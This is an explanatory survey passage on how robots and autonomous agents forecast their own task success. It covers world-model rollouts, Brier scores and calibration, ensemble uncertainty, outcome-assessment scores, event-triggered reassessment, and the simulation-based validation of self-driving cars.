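In CartPole, a cart moves left or right to balance a pole, and a run succeeds if the pole stays upright for the whole episode. In Pusher, a two-jointed arm must push a ball to a target, and the ball must be moving slowly when it arrives. Both environments had a deterministic version and a stochastic one, in which random noise disturbed the agent's actions. Pusher also had a partially observable version, in which the arm's strength varied between 50% and 100% and the state did not include it.

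Acharya and colleagues compared the recurrent VAE with two simpler models. One was a deterministic recurrent network of similar size, which has a memory but no randomness. The other was a probabilistic multilayer perceptron (MLP), which draws each next state from a bell curve but has no memory of earlier steps. The Brier scores were as follows:

| Environment | Recurrent VAE | Probabilistic MLP | Deterministic recurrent network |
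|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, deterministic | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole, stochastic | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| **CartPole, average** | **0.145** | **0.218** | **0.312** |
| Pusher, deterministic | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher, stochastic | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher, partially observable | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |
| **Pusher, average** | **0.088** | **0.199** | **0.162** |

The averages cover 1,000 forecasts for CartPole and 1,000 starting conditions for Pusher. At that sample size, the standard error of a Brier score is at most 0.016, so the recurrent VAE's lead on both averages is too large to be luck, though its 0.005 lead over the MLP on deterministic CartPole could easily be.

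The deterministic network can only forecast certain success or certain failure, so its Brier score is the share of forecasts it got wrong. On stochastic CartPole it was wrong 48.5% of the time, about as often as a coin toss, because it cannot represent noise that may or may not topple the pole. The MLP does represent noise, but its score there was also worse than 0.25, the score from always forecasting a 50% chance of success.

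The score of 0.088 on Pusher is hard to interpret because the published comparison does not include a constant-forecast baseline. If the arm succeeded in 90% of all runs, predicting 90% for every starting state would score 0.09. The same problem affects the partially observable version, where the recurrent VAE had its lowest score, 0.060. Hiding the arm's strength can't have made the future easier to predict, but a weaker arm may have failed more consistently, which would lower the score any forecaster could achieve.

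### What memory adds when part of the state is hidden

An observer can judge an arm's strength by how far it moves in response to each command. But a forecast made before deployment starts from one real state, with no movements to observe, so the model can't infer how strong this particular arm is. Memory helps by keeping the strength consistent within each rollout.

Suppose an arm has to move a ball 8 centimetres in ten pushes. Each push moves it 1 centimetre at full strength and half a centimetre at half strength. The strength stays the same within a run, and all values between half and full are equally likely. The arm succeeds whenever its strength is at least 80%, which happens in 40% of runs.

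A model with memory can reproduce this. If the first simulated push is weak, the later ones are weak too. A model without memory in effect samples a new strength for every push, so strong and weak pushes tend to cancel out. Nearly every simulated run then moves the ball about 7.5 centimetres, and only about 14% reach the target. If the arm made a hundred smaller pushes instead of ten, almost no runs would reach it.

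This probably partly explains the MLP's poor score of 0.211 on partially observable Pusher, where both models with memory did better. It can't be the full explanation, because the MLP did even worse on the deterministic version, which had no hidden strength. Acharya and colleagues suggest that the MLP isn't designed for forecasting over many steps.

### Turning rollouts into statements

For one starting state in Pusher, Acharya and colleagues recorded four features of 100 rollouts:

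- how long the ball took to reach the target
- how long a joint of the arm was stuck
- when the arm first touched the ball
- the ball's highest speed

The researchers compared the distribution for each feature with 100 runs in the actual environment. The deterministic network gave the same value every time, usually close to the real average. An average is little help to a user with a deadline, because many runs can take more than 15 seconds even when the average is 12.

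With a distribution, the user chooses a limit and counts the rollouts within it. For example, the system could report "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds". From the same starting state, it estimated a 4% chance that the ball would exceed 0.8 metres per second. A user who needs a 10-second limit can recount the same rollouts.

These percentages are rough estimates. If 4 out of 100 rollouts have a given outcome, its long-run rate in the model could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, and that range does not account for errors in the model.

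Giving the counts shows part of this uncertainty. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), participants read that a robot estimated it could put a Coke can in a basket "3/5 times, or 60% of the time". They also read how it might fail and that it had succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts at a similar task. They then answered questions about whether a failure would surprise them and whether they would be comfortable with the robot doing the task in their home. Three successes out of five are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%, a range that readers cannot work out from "60%" alone.

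### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows how well calibrated a forecaster is. We group similar forecasts, such as all those between 70% and 80%, and plot each group as a point, with its average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of its runs that succeeded on the vertical axis. A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. If only 55 of 100 runs with forecasts around 75% succeed, the point falls below the diagonal and the forecasts are overconfident.

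On Pusher, the recurrent VAE's curve was closest to the diagonal, though not exactly on it. The deterministic network had points only at 0% and 100%. The MLP's forecasts also clustered towards 0% and 100%, as we would expect from a model in which random variation cancels out over a run.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose a robot succeeds from half of all starting positions. A forecast of 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Correctly forecasting 90% for easy starts and 10% for hard ones is equally well calibrated but has a better score of 0.09. The diagram also pools all the starts in a group, so overconfidence on wet floors can cancel out underconfidence on dry ones.

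The expected calibration error summarises the diagram as the average gap between the points and the diagonal, with larger groups weighted more heavily. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich used it in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment* to test a second model that predicts whether a robot's forecast of its own success is correct. The second model's inputs are the forecast, how the robot is doing against its performance standard, how much of the task is complete, and how far the situation is from the training examples. In a simulated navigation task and on a real Sawyer robot arm, it calibrated the forecasts as well as standard methods did. But two of its four inputs describe a task already under way, so it would need changes for use before deployment.

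### How far the evidence reaches

Acharya and colleagues checked their forecasts against simulators, which stood in for "real" environments. Their results show that a learned model can predict a simulator, which is a necessary first step, but a physical arm has friction, worn joints and delays that the Pusher simulator leaves out.

The states were also short lists of numbers, 4 for CartPole and 12 for Pusher, that gave the exact position and speed of each object. A robot with a camera would first have to work out where the ball is. The forecasts covered new starting points in environments where the model had trained, but not new combinations of conditions or conditions outside the training data.

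Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the model captured only aleatoric uncertainty, so its percentages don't indicate when a starting state lies outside the training data. Later that year, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed used several models together to estimate epistemic uncertainty as well (*Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, 2022).

### A robot that simulates its own task

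In *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance*, also from 2022, Frasca and Scheutz used a much simpler kind of model to make forecasts for a physical robot. They gave the robot a script of named actions, such as moving to a table or picking up a gear. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can start, and success conditions, which hold if it works. As the robot operates, it records how often each action succeeds when its preconditions hold, and how long the action takes.

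To assess a task, the robot works through the script in simulation. For each action it checks the preconditions, draws a duration and an outcome from its records, and updates its description of the world. Repeating the simulation gives the likelihood of success, the most likely point of failure and the expected time to completion. An operator can ask for all three in ordinary language. Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020) had already pursued this aim in *Can you do this?*, which deals with robots that discuss their performance before, during and after a mission.

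For a simple script, the robot could multiply the actions' success rates. Frasca and Scheutz prefer simulation, which follows each failure's consequences through the script, because a failure may only matter later, or not at all. Suppose the caddy, a tray for parts, slips from the gripper. The robot can still drive to the next table, because driving doesn't require holding anything, and the task fails only when the robot tries to put the caddy down. If instead the arm ends up in the wrong position and no later action depends on that position, the task may still succeed.

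Because each action depends only on its own preconditions, the robot can also assess some new situations and new plans. If someone removes all the small gears from the room, its record of fetching large gears still applies. But the robot ignores anything the preconditions leave out. Frasca and Scheutz note that if a lowered arm makes driving harder, the robot can't account for this unless somebody adds the arm's position to the preconditions.

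### Forecasts against real runs on FetchIt

Frasca and Scheutz tested the method on FetchIt, a robotics competition task. The robot has to collect screws, gears and gearbox parts from tables around an arena, put them in a caddy and deliver the caddy to an inspection table. The robot's base is 56 centimetres across, and the tables leave it a space only 2 metres square.

The robot first made 25 attempts to fetch each object and 25 to assemble a full caddy. It then simulated two tasks, fetching a large gear and assembling a caddy, 15 times each. The physical robot also performed each task 15 times to measure "actual" performance. The test conditions were familiar, with no obstacles in the arena, adequate lighting, and object locations that the robot knew in advance.

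For the gear, Frasca and Scheutz report that the simulation accurately forecast the success rate and correctly identified picking up the gear as the most likely point of failure. But 15 runs are only enough to detect large errors. If the true success rate were 80% both in simulation and in reality, two sets of 15 runs would often differ by 15 percentage points through chance alone. This robot can easily run more simulations, so the number of real runs is the main constraint.

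Frasca and Scheutz compared actual and simulated completion times using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. The divergence was about 0.3 for fetching the gear and 4.9 for assembling the caddy. They attribute the higher figure to the larger number of actions in the second task.

The two figures show that the longer forecast was worse, but not by how many minutes. The divergence rises sharply when a real run takes a time that had almost no probability in the simulation. If one of the 15 real runs took a time with a one-in-a-million probability in the simulation, that run alone would add about 0.74 to the divergence.

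Longer tasks also magnify small errors in the records. Assembling a caddy involves six fetches. If each succeeds 85% of the time but the robot's recorded rate is 90%, the forecast for all six is 53% when the true figure is 38%. A 5-point error in the recorded rate is quite likely after 25 attempts, since the standard error for an action with an 85% success rate is then about 7 points.

The robot also failed in a way the simulation had not predicted. It filled the caddy but could not deliver it, because its motion planner found no path for the arm to grasp the caddy. Frasca and Scheutz expect more training data to cover more such cases. A failure that occurs in 5% of attempts has a 28% chance of not appearing in 25 attempts, and the robot can't simulate a failure that is absent from both its records and its script.

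The same research group later used these success rates to choose between plans. In *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices* (Thierauf, Law and colleagues, 2024), a robot multiplies the success rates of each plan's actions and picks the plan with the highest product. This assumes that the actions succeed or fail independently, which the researchers admit is sometimes inaccurate.

Suppose a gripper is jammed on 10% of days and works perfectly on the rest. Each grasp has a 90% success rate overall, so a forecast that treats grasps as independent gives a plan with three grasps a 73% chance of success. The plan actually succeeds on 90% of days, because the three grasps work or fail together. As with the hidden arm strength in Pusher, the error comes from treating a lasting condition as if it were redrawn at each step.

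Thierauf and colleagues dealt with this by having the robot consider its recent actions together. When they blocked the gripper with a small piece of plastic, the robot could infer a jam from the failed grasps and switch to success rates recorded during earlier jams. It can infer a jam only after a grasp has failed, so a forecast made at the start of the day still has to allow for both a jammed and a working gripper.

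## 2022–2025: forecasts that report their own uncertainty

A single world model, like the one behind Acharya and colleagues' first forecasts, can give the same "96%" forecast for a ramp steeper than any in its data as for a familiar corridor. Over the next three years, researchers looked for ways to show when such forecasts might be unreliable. Some compared the predictions of several models, some checked predictions against observations once the task had started, and one group predicted performance without simulating the future.

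### When several models disagree

One remedy is to train several networks on the same recordings, each starting from different random weights, and measure how much their forecasts differ. On the steep ramp, for example, the robot may climb in one network's rollouts and slide back in another's.

In their second paper of 2022, Acharya and colleagues did this with an ensemble of recurrent autoencoders. They separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty using entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The calculation is

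aleatoric uncertainty = average entropy of the models' separate predictions

epistemic uncertainty = entropy of their combined prediction − aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose two models forecast whether a robot will get up a ramp. If each gives it a 50% chance, the combined forecast is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each separate forecast also has an entropy of 1 bit, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one model gives 100% and the other 0%, the combined forecast is still 50%, but each separate forecast has zero entropy, so all the uncertainty is epistemic.

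Acharya and colleagues applied the calculation to predicted positions and speeds in Pusher, where the arm had 30 seconds to get the ball to its target. The researchers trained and ran the "noisy" models with random disturbances to the arm's actions. For the "unfamiliar" condition, they took models trained in the deterministic version and started them from states outside the training range.

| Condition | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) | Forecast chance of success |
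|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.129 | 0.376 | 99.6% |
| Noisy | 0.286 | 0.508 | 75.2% |
| Unfamiliar | 0.153 | 0.690 | 84.3% |

Disagreement was highest in the unfamiliar condition, as it should be, which supports using it as an alarm. The success forecast alone would not have signaled that the condition was unfamiliar, because it was higher there than in the noisy condition the models had trained on. But Acharya and colleagues don't report how often the arm actually succeeded from the unfamiliar states, so we can't tell whether the forecast of 84.3% was too high.

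Epistemic uncertainty is also a rather imprecise warning of unfamiliar states. It exceeded aleatoric uncertainty in all three conditions, including the two that the models knew. A threshold of 0.6 bits would pick out the unfamiliar states in this table, but there is no reason to expect it to work for another robot. The models also didn't fully separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They showed 0.129 bits of aleatoric uncertainty in the deterministic version, which contains no chance events. The researchers planned to check whether their method counts some uncertainty twice, and they returned to the subject in *Learning to forecast aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties over long horizon trajectories* (2023).

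The spread of the success forecasts would be a more direct warning than uncertainty about the ball's position, which is only a rough guide because the models may disagree a good deal about the ball's path and still agree that it arrives. An average forecast of about 84% could come from five models that all give 84% or from five that give 99%, 98%, 97%, 95% and 32%, and an operator would want to know which.

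### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

An untrained-for ramp is only one reason why a forecast may be wrong. The planner may choose poor actions, or it may be pursuing something other than what the user wanted. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, describe a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence that scores such problems separately. "Self-confidence" here means a set of computed indicators, with five factors:

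- *Outcome assessment* asks whether the results that the system can expect meet the user's standard.
- *Solver quality* compares the system's planning method with an optimal or trusted one.
- *Model quality* measures how well the system's model and data match the real world.
- *Alignment quality* concerns whether the system has interpreted the user's command as the user meant it.
- *Past experience* draws on performance in similar earlier tasks, much as HRL's depth-of-experience estimate draws on the car's log.

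Israelsen and colleagues give detailed methods for computing outcome assessment and solver quality. For the other three factors, which include model quality, they discuss the difficulties and some promising approaches but give no full method. This gap matters because the factors depend on one another. Outcome assessment counts results in rollouts, so a high score means little if the model that generates them is poor.

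The framework borrows from ordinary engineering the idea of a safety margin. Someone designing a bridge wants it to carry the expected load with plenty to spare, and wants more to spare when the load is uncertain. Outcome assessment applies this to rollouts by measuring how far each result falls above or below a standard, R*, that the user sets. As Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, give it, the formula is

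OA = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM).

The upper partial moment, UPM, is the average amount by which rollouts exceed R*, counting those below it as zero. The lower partial moment, LPM, is the average shortfall, counting those above it as zero. The score runs from −1, when every rollout falls short, to 1, when none does.

Suppose the delivery robot has ten minutes to reach the fourth floor and we run ten rollouts of each of two strategies:

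| Strategy | On time | Late | Success rate | UPM | LPM | OA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 8 runs, each 1 minute early | 2 runs, each 4 minutes late | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Service lift | 8 runs, each 4 minutes early | 2 runs, each 1 minute late | 80% | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.88 |

These strategies succeed equally often, but the lift scores much higher on the outcome assessment.

It is less sensible if the parcel has to catch a courier who leaves at exactly 10 minutes. Then only the success rate matters, and the score can rank strategies in the wrong order. A strategy that arrives 10 minutes early in 60% of runs and 1 minute late in the rest scores 0.88. One that arrives 1 minute early in 95% of runs and 10 minutes late in the rest scores only 0.31.

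The score also ignores the size of the margin when every rollout meets the target. LPM is then zero and the score is 1, whether the robot arrives five minutes early or one second early. A robot that always arrives one second early would repeatedly be late if the floor were slightly slippery. The score therefore needs to be read alongside the distribution of results, and a user who wants a safety margin can build it into R*, for example by setting a target of nine minutes when the limit is ten.

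### From rewards to results that people recognise

In the original version, R* was a total reward, which means little to a user who didn't write the reward function. Conlon and colleagues use a later version, generalized outcome assessment (GOA), that works with any result a user can name, such as battery charge or targets visited. It sorts the possible results into ranked classes and asks the user for the lowest acceptable class, z*. The two moments become

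upper = sum over acceptable classes of (z − z* + 1) × P(z)

lower = sum over worse classes of (z* − z) × P(z),

where P(z) is the share of rollouts in class z. The score again divides their difference by their sum. The extra 1 ensures that a result exactly at the standard counts as a success.

The number of classes can change the score. With two classes, pass and fail, and a success rate of p, the upper moment is p and the lower is 1 − p, so the score is 2p − 1, which is the success rate on a different scale. With a hundred classes, a few very bad results can outweigh many narrow successes.

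The system then labels the score "very good" above 0.5, "good" from 0.2 to 0.5, "fair" around zero, and "very bad" below −0.5. In the pass-or-fail case, "very good" therefore means a success rate above 75%. That label might suit a lunch delivery, but few people would apply it to a flight with a one-in-four chance of losing the aircraft.

### The aircraft study

Conlon and colleagues tested this method entirely in Gazebo, a physics simulator, using a fixed-wing surveillance aircraft with a wingspan of 2.6 metres. In each 60-second mission, the aircraft had to pass within 25 metres of as many of six targets as possible while saving battery and avoiding the ground.

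The researchers first recorded 40,000 one-minute flights with random control movements and trained a recurrent network on them to predict the aircraft's motion. A planner used the network to choose each action, so the network was part of the policy under test. The forecast in the assessment came from Gazebo, which simulated the results of those actions.

They ran 25 rollouts in calm air and 25 in a constant wind of about 7 metres per second. On average, the aircraft finished with 52% of its battery in calm air and 27% in wind, with a standard deviation of 23 points in each case. It visited three targets in calm air with almost no variation. In wind it averaged 2.5, with a range from none to four. From these results the method would give an operator the following answers:

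| Question | Calm air | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least 40% of the battery remain? | Very good | Very bad |
| Will it reach a first target within 20 seconds? | Very good | Very good |
| Will it visit at least three targets? | Very good | Fair |
| Will it visit at least four targets? | Very bad | Very bad |

Averages of 3 and 2.5 look similar, but the answers about three targets would show an operator who needs three that the wind makes the mission risky.

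If the final battery charges follow a bell curve with the reported averages and spread, about 30% of calm flights would end below 40% charge, although the system's answer is "very good". About 29% of windy flights would end above 40%, although the answer is "very bad". Conlon and colleagues describe these phrases as signalling high certainty of success or failure, which is much more certainty than these odds support. A figure such as "about 7 flights in 10" would be more useful to an operator.

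Even if all 25 rollouts succeed, the simulator's true failure rate could still be as high as 11%. For the question about the first target, a flight that reaches no target has no arrival time, and leaving such flights out of the analysis would make the answer look better than it should.

The study did not test how well the statements matched what happened, because it had no second set of flights, real or simulated, to compare them with. The scores responded to wind in the expected direction, but Conlon and colleagues themselves call wind's effect on the underlying performance obvious. Both winds were also steady and known in advance, so the study did not test gusts or wrong weather reports.

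No supervisors took part, but Conlon and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such reports helped people decide when to rely on delivery vehicles and ground robots. They leave open how to present the information to someone in charge of an aircraft, since events move faster in flight.

### Simulating again when predictions fail

A forecast made before take-off is out of date once the wind changes. Repeating the rollouts all the time would solve this, but in the aircraft study one set of 25 took about 47 seconds, most of the length of the mission. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, proposed repeating them only when something unexpected happens. Their method, event-triggered generalized outcome assessment, works as follows:

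1. Before the task, the robot runs rollouts, reports a score and stores the predicted state for each moment.
2. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction for that moment.
3. If the observation is too improbable, it runs new rollouts from its present state, reports a new score and replaces the stored predictions.

The comparison uses a "surprise index", the total probability of all observations less likely than the one that occurred. If the model predicts that the robot will be 6 metres along its route, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the robot is actually 4 metres along, the index is about 0.046. With a threshold of 0.05, an index this low would trigger new rollouts.

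The 2023 experiment simulated a delivery robot on a 50-by-50 grid. The robot had to choose among three destinations and cross ground with craters, which could break it, and dust, which made its movements erratic. The robot's map stayed correct in one version, while in the other the obstacles moved at the tenth step and the map was not updated. The researchers ran 100 deliveries for each way of choosing a destination.

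With a correct map, a single forecast before the task led to significantly more deliveries than choosing at random, and the event-triggered method did no better than the single forecast. When the obstacles moved, the event-triggered method did significantly better than both. This is a fair demonstration that updating is useful, but the test was favourable because the robot's model matched the environment exactly except for the map, and its sensors could correct the map before it reached a crater.

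*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024), by the same three researchers, tested the method on a real wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal, in a space of 4 by 10 metres. Its world model was the physics simulator Webots. The robot drove over sandbags that the model included, over sandbags that it didn't include, or towards a cardboard box that appeared in its path. The researchers ran 20 trials of each. The predictions matched the observations significantly less well when the sandbags or box were missing from the model, as in a simulated version of the test. This shows that the trigger responds to real surprises, but not that the forecasts were right, because the live trials didn't compare predicted success rates with actual ones.

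The researchers measured accuracy only in simulation, by comparing the triggered scores with scores from rollouts repeated throughout the drive. If Webots modeled the robot's grip incorrectly, both sets of scores would be wrong, and the measured error could still be zero. Across the seven thresholds tested, higher thresholds triggered new assessments more often and tracked the constantly updated score more closely (a correlation of −0.75 between threshold and error), but took more computing time. Checking an observation took 0.003 seconds, while each new assessment, with only ten rollouts, took about 46 seconds.

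The threshold is hard to choose. With three coordinates checked every second, even a perfect model would fall below 0.05 on at least one in about 14% of checks if the coordinates varied independently. In their threshold tests, Conlon and colleagues set a minimum spread of 1 metre on the predictions to keep an overconfident model from making every small deviation look extraordinary. But with that spread, a threshold of 0.05 is crossed only when the robot is about 2 metres out of place, which is half the width of the test area.

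A bigger difficulty is that new rollouts help only if the model has changed. In the threshold tests, the robot could sense the rough ground and the wall, and it added them to its model before simulating again. If it had only noticed that it was moving too slowly, the new rollouts would have started from the right place but still simulated normal ground ahead, so the forecast would have been wrong in the same way. A robot can also sense an obstacle without knowing whether it can be driven over. The 2024 paper gives the example of a concrete block and a cardboard box of the same size, where a robot might be able to drive over only the box.

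The researchers finished with ten live runs in which Conlon acted as supervisor. When someone placed a box in the robot's path, the robot stopped and fell behind its predicted position, and new rollouts produced a report of "very bad confidence". After Conlon steered it round the box, the next report was "very good confidence" and the robot drove on to its goal. The whole cycle works on real hardware, but because Conlon designed the method and knew about the box, these runs can't show whether other people would make better decisions with it. The wheeled robot could also wait while it simulated, which a fixed-wing aircraft can't do because it has to keep moving to stay in the air.

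### Checking assumptions instead of simulating

A robot's software depends on many assumptions, for example that the camera image is clear and the wheels turn at the expected speed. When these fail, the robot usually does worse. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues tracked whether such assumptions held to predict performance without any rollouts.

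The designers list the assumptions and write a small program, a checker, to test each one. They add "progress checkers" for measures such as average speed. The robot then performs the task many times under good and bad conditions and records the checkers' outputs and how much longer the task took than planned. To make a forecast, it finds the past moments whose checker outputs most resemble the present ones.

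Suppose a robot has been driving for 40 seconds, its planner expects another 100, and the time limit is 220. In the three most similar past cases, the rest of the task took 1.2, 1.5 and 2 times as long as planned, which would give total times of 160, 190 and 240 seconds. If the cases are weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by similarity, the forecast chance of finishing in time is 80%, the combined weight of the first two cases.

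Cao and colleagues tested this on two simulated navigation tasks and on a real Sawyer robot arm that had to arrange nine blocks within 300 seconds. The arm's forecasts were based on 30 training runs, and the researchers tested them on 30 more with different starting layouts. Unlike the aircraft study, this one compared forecasts with what the robot then did. In all three tasks, runs that later failed had clearly lower forecasts on average, and the difference appeared early. Assumption checkers were much better than progress checkers at the start of the navigation and block tasks, because a bad camera image is visible before it causes any delay.

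But like a world model, the method can fail outside its data. Cao and colleagues trained the navigation forecasts on robots whose wheels pulled to one side by up to 2 units, then damaged a robot mid-task so that it pulled by 4.5 and drove in circles. The checkers detected the fault at once, but the forecast stayed high for a long time because the most similar past cases were milder faults that the robot had overcome.

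A missing or broken checker causes a different failure. In one run, a person moved each block away as the arm reached for it, and the checker meant to detect moving objects didn't work. Forecasts based on the assumption checkers alone continued to favour success. The progress checkers lowered the forecast after 30 to 40 seconds because the arm was clearly making no progress. This is a good reason to use both kinds of checker.

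The method is also laborious to implement. For one navigation task, the robot's own software took about 1,100 lines of code and the self-assessment took more than 2,700. In return, the operator gets a forecast within moments and a reason for it, such as a noisy camera. Rollouts work better when the plan is new, because they can simulate its consequences without a record of similar attempts. The two approaches would work well together, since a checker that finds a noisy camera could warn the operator that rollouts simulated with a clear camera no longer apply. Cao and colleagues suggest integrating their method with Factorized Machine Self-Confidence.

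### Letting the estimate choose the strategy

All these methods produce competence estimates for a person to use. In MUSE (Valiente and Pilly, 2024), the agent instead uses the estimates to make its own decisions. On a task unlike those in its training, it follows the strategy with the highest predicted probability of success. An error that raises every score equally does not change its choice, just as it does not change the AUC.

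An error in the forecast for one strategy can change the agent's choice, though. Suppose five models all give a familiar strategy an 80% chance of success, but give a new one 99%, 98%, 97%, 95% and 32%. An agent that compares averages will choose the new strategy, which averages about 84%, while one that compares the lowest forecasts will choose the familiar strategy. If failure would do little harm, trying the new strategy is probably right, because the attempt also shows which model was wrong. On an icy bridge, it would be better to use the familiar strategy, or to stop and ask for help.

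## 2016–2026: simulated driving and rare crashes

In the aircraft study, 25 rollouts were enough to show that wind made the aircraft miss targets, because it missed often. Fatal car crashes are so rare that 25,000 short rollouts would probably contain none, even if the car were much more dangerous than a human driver. Test drives on real roads have the same problem, which is one of the main reasons developers of self-driving cars rely on simulation.

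In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than the US rate in 2013. That rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn). A fleet that only matches the human rate should have at most a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives

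n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one death occurred during that driving, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of passing the test by covering 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to measure a death rate near the human one to within 20%. Testing for less serious failures takes much less driving. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would meet the 95% standard.

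Fleets have since grown, and the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reported nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles when it announced a new simulator. At the 2013 rate for human drivers, about two deaths would be expected over that distance, so even this record provides little evidence about fatalities. Waymo also drove much of that distance while carrying passengers, so those miles couldn't have informed its decision to start passenger service. Miles driven with old software are evidence about a new version only if the update didn't change how the car handles dangerous situations.

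### From recorded scenes to generated ones

The simplest way to get a realistic scenario is to replay a recorded one. Suppose a test car once followed a cyclist down a narrow street, with a van behind it. Engineers can load that scene, start the car a little faster or closer to the cyclist, and let the current policy drive. The street and the cyclist's path are real, but the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. If the policy brakes earlier than the original driver did, the van will drive into the car, and the simulation will count a crash that an attentive van driver would have avoided.

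Engineers can fix this by giving the other road users policies of their own, so that the van brakes too. The result then depends on how realistically these simulated drivers behave. If they give way more readily than real drivers, the policy being tested will look safer than it is.

Once the simulated car leaves the recorded path, the simulator must also generate new camera images. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes simulators that regenerate sensor data from the log. One common technique reconstructs the scene in three dimensions from the recording. According to Waymo, such reconstructions break down when the simulated route differs too much from the original, because the cameras never recorded some areas visible from the new route, such as the space behind a parked lorry.

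A learned world model can fill in the missing parts of a scene or generate all of it, with new images for every camera as the car moves. *ZYT-World* (2026) introduces one of these models and explains why the generated images have to match the production car's cameras in number, calibration, resolution and pixel statistics. If they don't, the policy may miss a pedestrian because of the mismatch, and the test will record a perception error that would not happen on the road.

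How often the model exchanges information with the policy also matters. GAIA-2, a 2025 model from the British company Wayve, gives engineers detailed control over common and rare multi-camera scenes (*GAIA-2*, 2025), but it generates a full clip at a time, according to *ZYT-World*. A policy can't swerve halfway through a clip that already exists, so a closed-loop test needs a model that generates shorter pieces.

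### What Waymo and Wayve report

Waymo adapted its simulator, the Waymo World Model, from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. It generates both camera images and lidar data, which are distance measurements made with lasers. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the road layout and other road users, or describe a scene in words. They can ask, for example, whether a car that gave way could safely have gone ahead. The company's demonstrations include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant.

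Waymo describes the results as highly realistic but gives no figures on how closely simulated drives agree with real ones. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also notes that there are no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Simulated miles reduce only sampling error, so the billions that Waymo's cars have driven can't simply be counted toward the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock asked for. Without a comparison with real driving, nobody outside the company can judge the model error.

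Wayve makes a stronger claim for GAIA-3, the successor to GAIA-2. James (2025) reports in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that, according to the company, early studies show that simulated tests closely mirror real driving results, and GAIA-3 has cut rejection rates for synthetic tests fivefold. James gives no measure of how closely the simulated and real results agree. A lower rejection rate means that fewer generated tests are wasted, but a usable test can still produce the wrong result about a crash. Wayve is working with Warwick Manufacturing Group, at the University of Warwick, on a government-funded project to validate such models for safety evaluation.

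### Comparisons with the road

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a technical report by the car and phone maker Xiaomi, compares how six versions of a driving policy performed in the company's world model and in real vehicles. The versions ranked similarly in both, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. A negative correlation can indicate agreement when a high number is good on one measure and bad on the other, as with a driving score and a count of interventions by a safety driver.

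With only six versions, a correlation of magnitude 0.88 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.99, and one of 0.84 with a true value from about 0.09 to 0.98. Correlation, like the AUC, also does not measure the absolute level of the results, so it can help a company choose between versions but not decide whether the best one is safe enough.

Luo and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, compared individual events instead of whole policies. They replayed each road event for 2 seconds and then simulated the next 8 in closed loop. They report a high correlation between simulated and road measurements. The replay puts the simulated car in a real situation, and 8 seconds leave little time for errors to build up. But they aimed to estimate average performance, and they stress that measuring the extremes is a separate and critical part of validation.

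This limitation matters a great deal for crashes. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) treats how closely a driving simulator matches real driving as part of any claim based on it. It also recommends reporting rare events separately, because average urban driving is a weak test. A simulator could reproduce thousands of uneventful journeys and still be wrong about how a car skids in the last second before a collision.

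Recordings of real traffic contain few collisions, so a model trained only on them has little to learn from and may simulate crashes poorly. Xiaomi's team added synthetic collisions using CARLA, a conventional driving simulator, by disturbing the behaviour of either the test car or a nearby vehicle. They also used video generators to add hazards to scenes based on 10,000 real clips, checked the prompts for details like plausible braking distances, and removed poor videos by hand. This is probably better than leaving collisions out, but the model then learns about crashes partly from other simulators and may have inherited their errors.

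### Sampling danger more often than it occurs

Even a perfect simulator would waste most of its time on uneventful driving. Importance sampling avoids this by generating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for the change. It works as follows:

1. Engineers estimate how often each situation occurs on real roads. Call this probability p.
2. They choose a different probability, q, that makes dangerous situations common in the simulation.
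3. They draw situations according to q and run the policy in each.
4. They give each crash a weight of p/q, add up the weights and divide by the number of rollouts.

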